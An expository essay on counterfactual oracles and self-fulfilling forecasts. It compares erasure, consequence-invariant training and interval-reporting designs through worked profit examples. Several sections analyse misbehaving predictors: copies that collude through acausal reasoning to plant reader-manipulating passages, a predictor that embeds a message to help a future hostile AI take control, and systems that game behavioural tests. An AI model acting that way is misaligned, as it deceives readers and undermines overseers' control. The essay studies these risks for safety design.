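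Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. They warn that the two systems together search for a self-consistent forecast, which the design was meant to prevent. If there are several such forecasts, as in the newspaper's bank-run example, their predictions could settle near any of them.

Erasing forecasts more often helps only a little. If each device erased half of all forecasts, the two predictors would still answer 7.29. Adding predictors makes the problem worse, because readers are less likely to end up without a forecast. Three predictors with separate devices would answer about 10.499.

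A shared draw solves the problem. If the same random number decides whether both forecasts are erased, nobody reads either one when erasure happens, so both predictors do best to answer 6. The owner and the bank could take the number from a public randomness beacon, so that neither has to trust the other's equipment. But the draw would also have to cover every other predictor that investors might consult instead, and a rival company has little reason to erase its forecast because of someone else's draw.

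This problem can arise even if the predictor knows nothing about itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that writes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. In the story, an important person consults another predictor, known only for always being right. If that predictor's forecast doesn't come true in the story, the story is implausible and needs revision. Changing the forecast may also change the person's decision, so the rest of the story needs revision too. In discussion, the author conceded that such a search might not always reach a self-consistent forecast, but expected a good search to tend towards one.

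The essay suggests asking what would happen if people ignored all powerful predictors, including any built later. This would remove the feedback, but the answer would describe a world unlike ours, as already noted. Rubi and Johannes add that nobody can create such a world at random to score an answer. They also say it is unclear what counts as a predictor, since automated trading systems and even people can make self-fulfilling prophecies.

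They suggest assuming instead that a simple predictor with fixed answers replaces the oracle. If the simple predictor always announced a profit of 5, for example, the oracle would answer 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. This gives a single answer about a world close to ours, though it depends on which simple predictor the designers choose.

### Asking again after an erasure

The same arithmetic explains why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the owner from asking another predictor an erased question. If she would consult one replacement and then give up, the replacement answers 6 and the first predictor answers 7.78. With up to two replacements, the first predictor answers 8.86, and with up to three it answers 9.51.

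If she would keep asking until she got a forecast, the answers would approach 10.5 exactly. Erasure would then only delay the forecast, so the condition that nobody uses a forecast would never be met.

Some questions don't have this problem. A forum contributor described a person who will succeed unless a predictor tells him he will fail. Two counterfactual oracles would both forecast success, and reading either forecast wouldn't change the outcome. The ban matters when the replacement forecast would change the result, and the owner usually can't rule that out in advance.

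The ban also has to cover related questions. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want every answer so much that they will rephrase a question whose answer was erased. If the owner may not ask about the company's profit, she could ask how large a dividend it will be able to pay, or what its shares will be worth in a year. Investors could infer the profit from either answer and react to it, and the scorer would then record an outcome that a forecast had influenced.

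Another forum proposal was to have the predictor assume that all its later answers will be erased too, so that Alice could ask as often as she liked. A commenter pointed out that the forecast would then describe a world in which she asks repeatedly and never gets an answer. With an erasure probability of 0.01, five erasures in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion, and Alice would be unlikely to behave normally after seeing them.

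### Copies that reason alike

Predictors can also work together deliberately. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this for another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. Suppose the designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the rest. But if they can't score either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that gets both oracles released. The designers can prevent this by scoring and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second.

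Counterfactual oracles with separate random devices have a subtler incentive to manipulate readers. Suppose each predictor can add a passage to its answer that lowers its accuracy score by 0.25 whenever the system scores that answer. The passage persuades anyone who reads it to add 1 to the other predictor's score, if that score is still open. The table shows how much the owner's predictor gains on average per erasure of its answer, compared with when both predictors are honest.

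| Owner's predictor | Bank's predictor is honest | Bank's predictor adds the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 0 | 0.99 |
| Adds the passage | −0.25 | 0.74 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The owner's predictor scores 0.25 more by being honest, whatever the bank's predictor does, but both predictors score more if both add the passage than if neither does.

A predictor that follows causal decision theory treats the other predictor's answer as fixed and stays honest. An evidential predictor treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. It expects to gain by adding the passage if doing so makes it at least 26 percentage points more likely that the other predictor does the same. Two copies of the same program would easily meet this condition. An updateless predictor that treats both copies as following one policy would choose the policy that gives each of them 0.74.

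The encyclopedia-style entry *acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate. Rubi and Johannes warn that such reasoning can cancel the benefit of a predictor caring about only one question. The predictor may accept a less accurate answer today if this is evidence that its past and future copies are doing the same for it.

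Causal reasoning gives less protection if the bonus depends on cooperation. Suppose readers of the bank's passage add the bonus only if the owner's predictor has included a passage too. The 0.99 in the table then becomes zero. A causal predictor that expects the bank's predictor to include its passage now gains 0.74 by including one too, because its own answer causes readers to add the bonus.

A shared draw removes the bonus for answers given at the same time, since people read both or neither. But an erased answer about next year's profit remains unscored for a year, and the answer from next week's predictor could help it score well. To prevent this, the operators would have to stop reading answers from all such predictors until they had scored the erased one. If they ask one question a week, an erasure comes after about 100 weeks on average, and the 52 weeks that follow would leave them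 without forecasts about a third of the time.

Operators could try to find out how a system reasons. Hubinger and colleagues list possible tests for predictive models, such as asking what the model would do in a prisoner's dilemma against itself, or telling it that a copy in the next room can earn it a large future benefit by accepting a worse result now. These tests would catch a system that answers candidly, but a capable one might recognise the test and give the answer its operators hope for.

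### Payment from outside

The passage in the table works because somebody who has read one answer can raise the score of another. An outsider can have a similar effect without a second predictor. Suppose an investor owns shares in the company and would gain from a high public forecast. After each erasure, he bribes whoever runs the scorer to record a profit of 10. The predictor then learns to answer 10, and the investor gains whenever the owner publishes the predictor's forecast.

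Forum contributors have discussed a stranger version, in which the outsider is a hostile AI system that does not yet exist. Suppose it comes to power after an erasure but before the scorer has recorded the outcome. It finds the stored answer and gives the predictor a perfect score if the answer contains a message that would have helped such a system take control, had people read it. A predictor that foresees this possibility has a reason to include the message. In most cases the device does not erase the answer, so people read the message and it helps such a system take control.

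The strength of this incentive depends on the kind of answer. Let h be the probability that the hostile system controls the scorer in time, and let δ be the distance by which the predictor would have to move its profit forecast to please it. An honest forecast loses 1 on average, and a perfect score is zero, so the predictor gains by moving its forecast only if

h × 1 > (1 − h) × δ².

If h is 1 in 1,000, δ can be at most about 0.03, which leaves little room for a message in a profit figure. A long written answer might be able to contain a message without being less accurate, and any positive h would then be enough. Asking only questions that resolve quickly reduces h, but one contributor expected people to be tempted to use longer or overlapping periods because they are more useful.

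The forum's main reply concerned the hostile system's incentives. The system gives the reward in a world where nobody read the answer, so it gains nothing there by giving it. It will do so only if it is willing to accept a loss in one world for the sake of another, as in counterfactual mugging. The danger therefore depends on the system's decision theory, but the loss may be no more than the effort of changing a number in the scorer. And with an erasure probability of 0.01, the world in which people read the answer is 99 times as likely as the one in which the system gives the reward.

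The contributor who raised the problem concluded that nobody should use predictors that give long answers, whether or not the predictors are counterfactual. Another thought this was too absolute, since such predictors might still be the best option, depending on the probabilities. Those probabilities are hard to estimate. The predictor would have to work out which message a system that does not exist would reward, and have reason to expect the reward. A weak predictor could do neither, so this objection mainly concerns the very capable predictors that Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind.

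They prove that the design is safe in a model with one predictor, one question and a secure scorer. *a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* argues that results of this kind hold within their models but fail once acausal trade is considered.

### What the training data leave open

Developers choose the data and the measure of error used to train a system, but they don't directly choose its motives, and many different motives may produce the same behaviour on those data.

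Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor trained on historical records, in which its answers never affected any outcome. When people start to read its forecasts, it could behave in at least three ways. It could predict the profit that follows publication, including the effect of its own forecast, and answer 10.5. It could predict what would happen if it made no forecast, and answer 6. Or it could expect a predictor to publish a forecast, but not recognise that the predictor is itself. If it expects that forecast to be 6, it will answer 7.8. All three systems perform equally well on historical records, so the developers can't tell from the training error which one they have built.

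Training on real erasures narrows the range of predictors that could result. The predictor has no information about whether the device will erase its answer, so a system that accounts for its influence answers 10.5 every time and loses an extra 20.25 whenever erasure happens. Training will move it towards 6. If the training data are historical records, a system might detect that the events are already over, predict them accurately, and still answer 10.5 when asked about next year.

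But erasures can correct only habits that reduce accuracy after an erasure. Suppose two predictors both answer 6 with equally accurate explanations, but one words its explanation so that the owner will ask easier questions later. They get the same score, so training does not favour the honest one. A predictor that would cooperate with its copies also looks like any other until cooperation benefits it.

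A predictor may describe a world in which nobody reads its answer because that is its goal, even though it knows that people probably will read it, or because it believes that nobody will. Rubi and Johannes think the second kind of predictor is safer, because a system that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try. But it is much harder to build, because the developers would have to remove every clue that such a predictor exists, and a capable system might infer its own existence just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

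Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce honest reporting. Reporting one's honest estimate is simpler than working out which report will earn the most, which takes the same estimate plus further calculation. Under a proper scoring rule, that extra calculation never improves the score in training. Rubi and Johannes also think it plausible that many training methods produce predictors that optimize only for the present question, but they know of no way to check this or make it more likely.

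### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid giving the predictor unwanted motives. Their proposed predictor learns from a fixed set of data to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities implied by those data and a broad set of initial beliefs.

Training must not favour or penalise a predictor because of the effects its answers would have if people used them. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the system and the choice among its saved versions. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, and training corrects it if those forecasts differ from the posterior. If the developers later observe a published forecast's effects, they may add these observations to the data for a new training run, but not feed them back into the current one.

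With erasure, a counterfactual oracle may still have an unsettled score while people read other answers, and an outsider could offer to raise that score. Here, training ends before anyone reads an answer, so no such score remains, though an outsider could still influence a system that was unsure whether its training was over. The forecasts also differ. Bengio and colleagues want a number to stay correct after it is released, so their system would normally publish 10.5 for the company.

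They express the requirement formally as a symmetry. Imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all initial probabilities unchanged, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Let σ be this relabelling, and let ν(Q′ | Q) be the probability that a training step turns predictor Q into Q′. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q)

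for every such relabelling. A process that favoured predictors for making heads more likely would break this rule, because it would treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart differently.

The rule protects only against steering that breaks a symmetry. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, forecasts influence whether a point on a line moves left or right, and the relabelling swaps left and right around zero. A predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the point to 5 from both sides, but it can steer the point to zero. They also concede that the requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

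They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail that withholds risky answers, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The ideal posterior determines the size of this increase.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the developers initialise a system at random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every stage of training,

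P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, so their average share across all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But if training could turn a band with one dangerous predictor in a billion into one containing only dangerous predictors, C would be a billion and the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The result therefore depends on how strong the argument is that C and R are small.

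For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a single false belief, such as the belief that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, might produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 1,000 held that belief, R could be about one in 1,000.

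Their case for a small C is that training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. Consequence-invariance contributes to the argument mainly by making a large C less likely, though it doesn't prove that C is small. Researchers could try to refute a claimed value of R by searching a band for dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm the value.

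The safety case also requires that nobody chose the data or the initial beliefs to steer the outcome. It requires the ideal posterior to be safe with the guardrail in place. Checking each answer separately does not establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and the bound will not show this. People could also deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

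Finally, the bound applies to a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several predictors to future work, so the owner and her bank would still have to deal with how each forecast affects the other.

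## What the answer is worth to someone who does use it

Suppose the random device lets a forecast through, and the owner reads that her company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig objects to this situation because the forecast leaves out the owner's reaction, which can affect the outcome. He argues that people consult a predictor to be influenced by what they learn, so she knew when she asked that the condition would probably be false.

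The size of the error depends on who reads the forecast. If the owner keeps it to herself and merely skips her market survey, the company earns 6.3, so the forecast is too low by 0.3. If she publishes it and investors believe the company will earn 6, it earns 7.8 and the error is 1.8. The error is larger if investors understand what the 6 means. If they all know the reaction function and expect each other to correct the forecast for its own effect, publishing the 6 leads to a profit of 10.5.

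For some questions, the difference between a world where the prediction is read and one where it isn't does not matter, and for others the owner wants to know what would happen if no one read it.

### Questions that reading leaves unchanged

Forecasts do not change the date of an eclipse, so a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it is just as accurate when somebody does. Erasure can still help protect against manipulative messages in such cases.

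A reader who only wants to know which option is best can tolerate some reaction. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a suitable class of questions for their low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. Let R(o′) be the reward for the answer o′, and let ∅ be a blank answer. A question is "top answer preserving" if

argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)],

where argmax means the answer with the highest expected reward. On the left, people have received a blank answer, and on the right they read the answer the oracle gives. If the two sides agree, an oracle that people read gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

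Unread forecasts for the 26 fictional companies can rank them correctly even when the figures are wrong. If the owner of a business magazine publishes the unread forecast for every company, each company earns 1.3 times its forecast. The forecasts are then wrong for every company that earns anything, but the company with the highest forecast still earns the most. Publishing only some of the forecasts could change the order. A company on course to earn 24 would earn 31.2 if the magazine published only its forecast, and would overtake a company on course to earn 25.

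Recommending a road can change which road is faster. Suppose a journey takes 20 minutes by the main road and 25 by the back road, but the main road takes 35 once every driver has heard that it is faster. "Take the main road" is then the right answer only as long as few drivers hear it.

The choice of reward matters too. Suppose one share would rise by 5% and another by 4%, and naming either of them adds 3 percentage points to its rise. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's share-picking example, the reward depends only on the named share's rank. An oracle whose answer people read would get the same reward for naming either share, because whichever it names will come first. If the reward depended on the size of the rise, the oracle would get more for naming the better share, which would rise by 8% instead of 7%. A counterfactual oracle names the better share under either reward, and that share still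 comes first after people have read the answer.

### Baselines and warnings

A bank considering a loan to the company might want the unread forecast even if it could have the published one. Suppose the company needs a profit of 7 to repay the loan. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, but only while investors keep believing such forecasts. The bank can learn from the unread forecast of 6 that repayment depends on their belief.

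A forecaster who issues a warning hopes that readers will prove it wrong. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) describes a teacher who tells a student that he is likely to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, so the teacher appears to have been mistaken, and other students may ignore her next warning. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of warnings in the 1980s that damage to the ozone layer would cause skin cancer. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, which reduced the use of the chemicals responsible. A critic later called the warnings exaggerated because the predicted disaster had not happened.

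Levmore distinguishes this from the case of a ship's captain who takes a longer route to avoid icebergs. Passengers notice that they arrive late but cannot judge the danger they avoided, and their complaints may lead the captain to take fewer precautions in future. Levmore attributes this to the difficulty of assessing risk and sees no paradox, because icebergs do not react to warnings.

Some invented numbers show how badly an ordinary record can misjudge the teacher. Suppose her students have an 80% chance of failing unless they hear a forecast above 50%, in which case they study and the chance falls to 30%. An expert teacher tells them 80%. Her expected quadratic loss is

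(0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.46.

A teacher who knows nothing and always says 50% has an expected loss of 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25. He has a better record than the expert, although far more of his students fail. If nobody hears the forecasts, the expert's expected loss is 0.16 and the teacher's is still 0.25, so scoring only erased forecasts correctly ranks the expert higher. The expert also has no self-consistent forecast to announce, since 80% of students fail after any forecast up to 50% and 30% fail after any higher one.

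Levmore reaches a similar conclusion about testing forecasters. He argues that people can properly judge a forecaster's skill only if the event is a natural one or if nobody hears or heeds the forecast. He suggests testing forecasters "in a black box, with no announcements", which is erasure without the random device. He also says that one trial is not enough, and that the forecaster must not be able to give different audiences different predictions and later point to the ones that came true. Storing a single answer before the draw prevents that kind of selection.

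Levmore also doubts that warnings always damage a teacher's reputation, since the student may be grateful for the push. A teacher can protect herself by giving a conditional forecast, such as "you will pass if you study three hours a day", but he expects a prediction of failure to be more likely to make the student act. If the teacher says "your chance of failing is 80% if you carry on as you are and 30% if you study", the first figure is the forecast that assumes the student won't use it, and the student can see why it may not come true.

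The timing of the measurement matters as well, because a prediction that people act on can look right at first and wrong later. Levmore imagines the investor Warren Buffett announcing that he avoids private equity firms, which invest in companies whose shares are not widely traded. Other investors withdraw their money and the firms lose value, which seems to confirm his view. But with less money to invest, the firms keep only their most promising projects, and their rate of return rises. Levmore says this theory would be hard to test, but it shows why a scorer should decide what to measure and when before anyone makes a forecast.

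### Measuring a forecast's influence

Armstrong proposed comparing forecasts made with and without the assumption of erasure. For the company, the two forecasts differ by 4.5. This difference combines the effect of publishing a forecast with the effect of adjusting it until it comes true. Publishing the unread forecast unchanged would raise the profit by only 1.8.

Measuring the influence of each possible announcement separately is more informative. If g(q) is the expected profit after announcing q, the influence of q is g(q) minus the profit with no forecast. This measure detects influence that Armstrong's comparison misses. For the company with a reaction of 2.4 + 0.6p, whose two forecasts are both 6, announcing 3 would lower the profit by 1.8.

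Bengio and colleagues use a measure of this kind to decide whether to release an answer. Let H be a specified harm and q the proposed answer. The measure is

max{0, logit P(H | do(release q)) − logit P(H | do(release nothing))},

where logit P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Suppose H is the failure of a bank, which has a probability of 0.05 if the system releases nothing and 0.25 if it releases its forecast. The measure is then about 1.85. An increase from 0.45 to 0.65 is also 20 percentage points, but the measure is only about 0.82. With a limit of 1, the system would withhold the first forecast and release the second.

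Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison takes making no prediction as the safe default. That assumption suits a bank better than a flood office. If half the residents would drown without a warning, a falsely reassuring forecast that left them in the same danger would have a measured influence of zero.

These measures rely on the predictor's own estimates, but the owner can check them by comparing profits after erasures with profits after she publishes 6. If profits vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, 25 erasures and a large number of publications would let her estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.2, which would be enough to tell an influence of 1.8 from one of 1.2.

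### Asking about every possible answer

The owner could avoid Heitzig's objection by asking about the world in which people read the forecast. But if the owner simply asked "what will the company earn?", the predictor could choose both the announcement and its effects. Fornasiere and colleagues instead propose asking how likely an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, for several values of q. The predictor may know that it would actually give a different answer.

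For the company, the replies would be:

| If the announcement is | The company will earn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 9.6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 11.4 |

The first line of this table is the unread forecast. The other lines describe the reaction function, so the owner can see what effect an announcement would have before she makes it. She can also find the announcement that would come true if she made it.

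Each question specifies the announcement, so the predictor gains nothing by misreporting its effect, provided the reply does not influence what people later announce. The newspaper's bank-run forecast, for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, shows how easily that condition can fail. Suppose the editor publishes a figure that the predictor has described as self-consistent, and then scores the prediction for that figure. The predictor's expected quadratic loss is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so it can gain by falsely denying that 60% is self-consistent. Decision markets have the same problem, with actions in place of announcements. Bengio and colleagues avoid it by keeping the effects of released answers out of the current training run.

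Their requirement that the predictor treat its announcements as interventions matters here too, because a predictor that treated an announcement of 12 as evidence might infer that the company was doing unusually well, and so forecast more than 11.4. Heitzig points out that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its announcements. If somebody hands it a list of possible announcements, conditioning and intervening give the same result.

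Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of what to publish to a separate program, the scaffold. It looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for the event y given the information x. This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction. If several answers satisfy it, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would select 10% for the bank run.

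If no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. In the epidemic example, where officials impose distancing only after a forecast above 50%, a forecast of exactly 50% has the smallest error, 50 percentage points, but makes many infections certain. A forecast of 51% is off by 51 points, but it leads officials to impose distancing, which prevents the epidemic. Choosing the forecast by error alone would therefore lead to the epidemic, while a rule that also accounts for harm could avoid it. People can inspect and debate such a rule, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

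### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig would prefer to give the oracle no choice about which forecast to make. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A high forecast attracts money and effort, while a low one discourages both. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the oracle announced them, and the probability of success is 0.4 if it refuses to answer.

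Any rule for picking one of the three numbers also helps to decide whether the start-up succeeds. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the answer that is least committal about the future. If that means the probability closest to one half, the choice is 0.8. But 0.8 is unstable. If readers believed the probability was 0.79, the actual probability would be about 0.788, and if the oracle kept correcting its forecast to match, the forecast would eventually reach 0.1.

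Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it refuses to answer. An obvious requirement is that f(C) belongs to C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have no number in common, so there is no smallest set to report. The uninformative answer "between 0 and 1" also always meets it. Readers might also narrow the set down, act on the part they believe, and bring about a probability outside that part.

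He therefore requires strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side is the set of probabilities that result when readers adopt any subset C′ of the announced set C. All of these probabilities must belong to C, so the answer stays true however readers narrow it down. Every number in C must also result from readers adopting some subset of C, so C contains no unnecessary numbers. The empty set is a subset of every set, so C always includes the baseline f(∅).

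Several sets may be strongly self-consistent, but one of them is contained in all the others. It can be found by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the reactions to all its subsets. The first step gives {f(∅)}, the second adds the reaction to announcing f(∅), and so on. The set never shrinks, because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists. It is called the least fixed point because another replacement leaves it unchanged. If the reaction is continuous and the set includes the limits of its own sequences, these steps lead to the solution, though there may be infinitely many of them. For an event that does not react to forecasts, the result is a single number.

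For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles people and pulls the probability of success back towards 0.4. The smallest solution then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out the optimistic forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9, because the process starts from 0.4 and each reaction is lower than the last, so it never reaches them. Heitzig also offers another version, the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number, which runs from 0.10 to 0.90. It treats the three forecasts alike but gives the founder much less information, and he leaves open which version is better.

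### The interval theorem and the company

A range with isolated values attached is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. His theorem makes their answer easy to calculate if two conditions hold. The reaction g(p) to a single number p must be continuous and never fall as p rises, and announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside the range of reactions to the numbers in it. The least fixed point is then the interval between the baseline a and p*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on.

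The answer runs from what would happen without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The start-up does not meet the second condition because of the pull towards 0.4, but a direct calculation still gives the interval one would expect from the theorem, from 0.1 to 0.4.

Heitzig proves a version for quantities other than probabilities, such as profits, when the reaction is linear. This version assumes that people react to the middle of the announced range. For the company, a is 6 and the sequence approaches the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5".

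If investors react to the midpoint, 8.25, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 8.25 = 9.15 on average. If they believe only the lowest figure, it earns 7.8, and if they believe only the highest, it earns 10.5. The expected profit always stays within the interval, but no way of reading the report puts it between 6 and 7.8. Those values are included only because the answer has to be an interval, and a reader who knows this can disregard the lowest two-fifths of it. The interval describes how the average profit depends on what people believe, not how much the profit might vary from year to year.

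The interval is 4.5 wide, the same as the difference between Armstrong's two forecasts, and like that difference, its width can be zero even when announcements can affect the outcome. For the company with a reaction of 2.4 + 0.6p and a baseline of 6, the interval shrinks to the single number 6, although other announcements would change the profit.

Warnings need the straight-line version, because the interval theorem does not cover reactions that fall as the forecast rises. Suppose a flood will cause damage of 10 if nobody hears a forecast and 10 − 0.5p after a forecast of p. The sequence is 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, alternating above and below the self-consistent value of about 6.7. The oracle reports "5 to 10". The upper end is the damage without a warning and the lower end is the damage after a forecast of 10, so the report shows both the danger and how much heeding that forecast reduces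 it.

Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle no choice once the reactions are known, but the result can depend heavily on the baseline. If ambiguity had no effect on the start-up, a baseline of 0.79 would give an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would give one from 0.81 to 0.9. A predictor that could shift its estimate of the baseline by 0.02 would therefore still have considerable influence over the founder's future. The rule needs an honest and accurate estimate of what would happen without a forecast.

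### Which answers an outcome can test

The approaches differ in what the predictor must know, who picks the answer, and how much of the prediction people can check afterwards.

| Approach | Answer for the company | What the predictor must know | Who or what selects the answer | What outcomes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke | 6 | Profit when nobody reads the forecast | The scoring rule, which has one best answer | The erased forecasts |
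| A question for each answer, as in Fornasiere and colleagues | A table of reactions | The reaction to every number | Whoever decides what to publish | The line for the published number |
| An intervention with a separate choice, as in Bengio and colleagues | 10.5 | The reaction to every number considered | Written rules that people audit | The reaction to the published number |
| A set, as in Heitzig | 6 to 10.5 | The baseline and the reactions to numbers and ranges | A mathematical rule fixed in advance | The reaction to the published range |

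Every approach except erasure relies on reactions to announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since only the report that the oracle actually gives can be compared with an outcome. Suppose the owner publishes 10.5 every year and the company earns 10.5 on average. This fits a company whose profit is 4.2 + 0.6p, but it also fits one that would earn 10.5 whatever the forecast. Although each forecast has been accurate, she cannot tell from the record whether the company would earn 6 or 10.5 without one.

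Publishing an interval does not solve this. If the owner always publishes "6 to 10.5" and investors react to the midpoint, she will observe an average profit of 9.15. This tests the predicted reaction to the interval, but not the forecasts at either end. A scorer could try to work back from 9.15 to what profit would have been without a forecast, as in a twin network, but would already need the reaction function.

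The owner could learn the reaction function by occasionally publishing other numbers at random. She could find the slope by publishing a forecast of 3 in a few years and 9 in a few others. But she would be giving investors figures she knew were wrong, and they might stop believing her forecasts, which would change the reaction she was trying to measure. Erasure withholds a forecast without deceiving anyone, but it tests only the first line of the table of reactions, the baseline from which Heitzig's interval starts.

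For that test, investors must know that the silence was ordered at random, so that they don't take it as bad news about the company.
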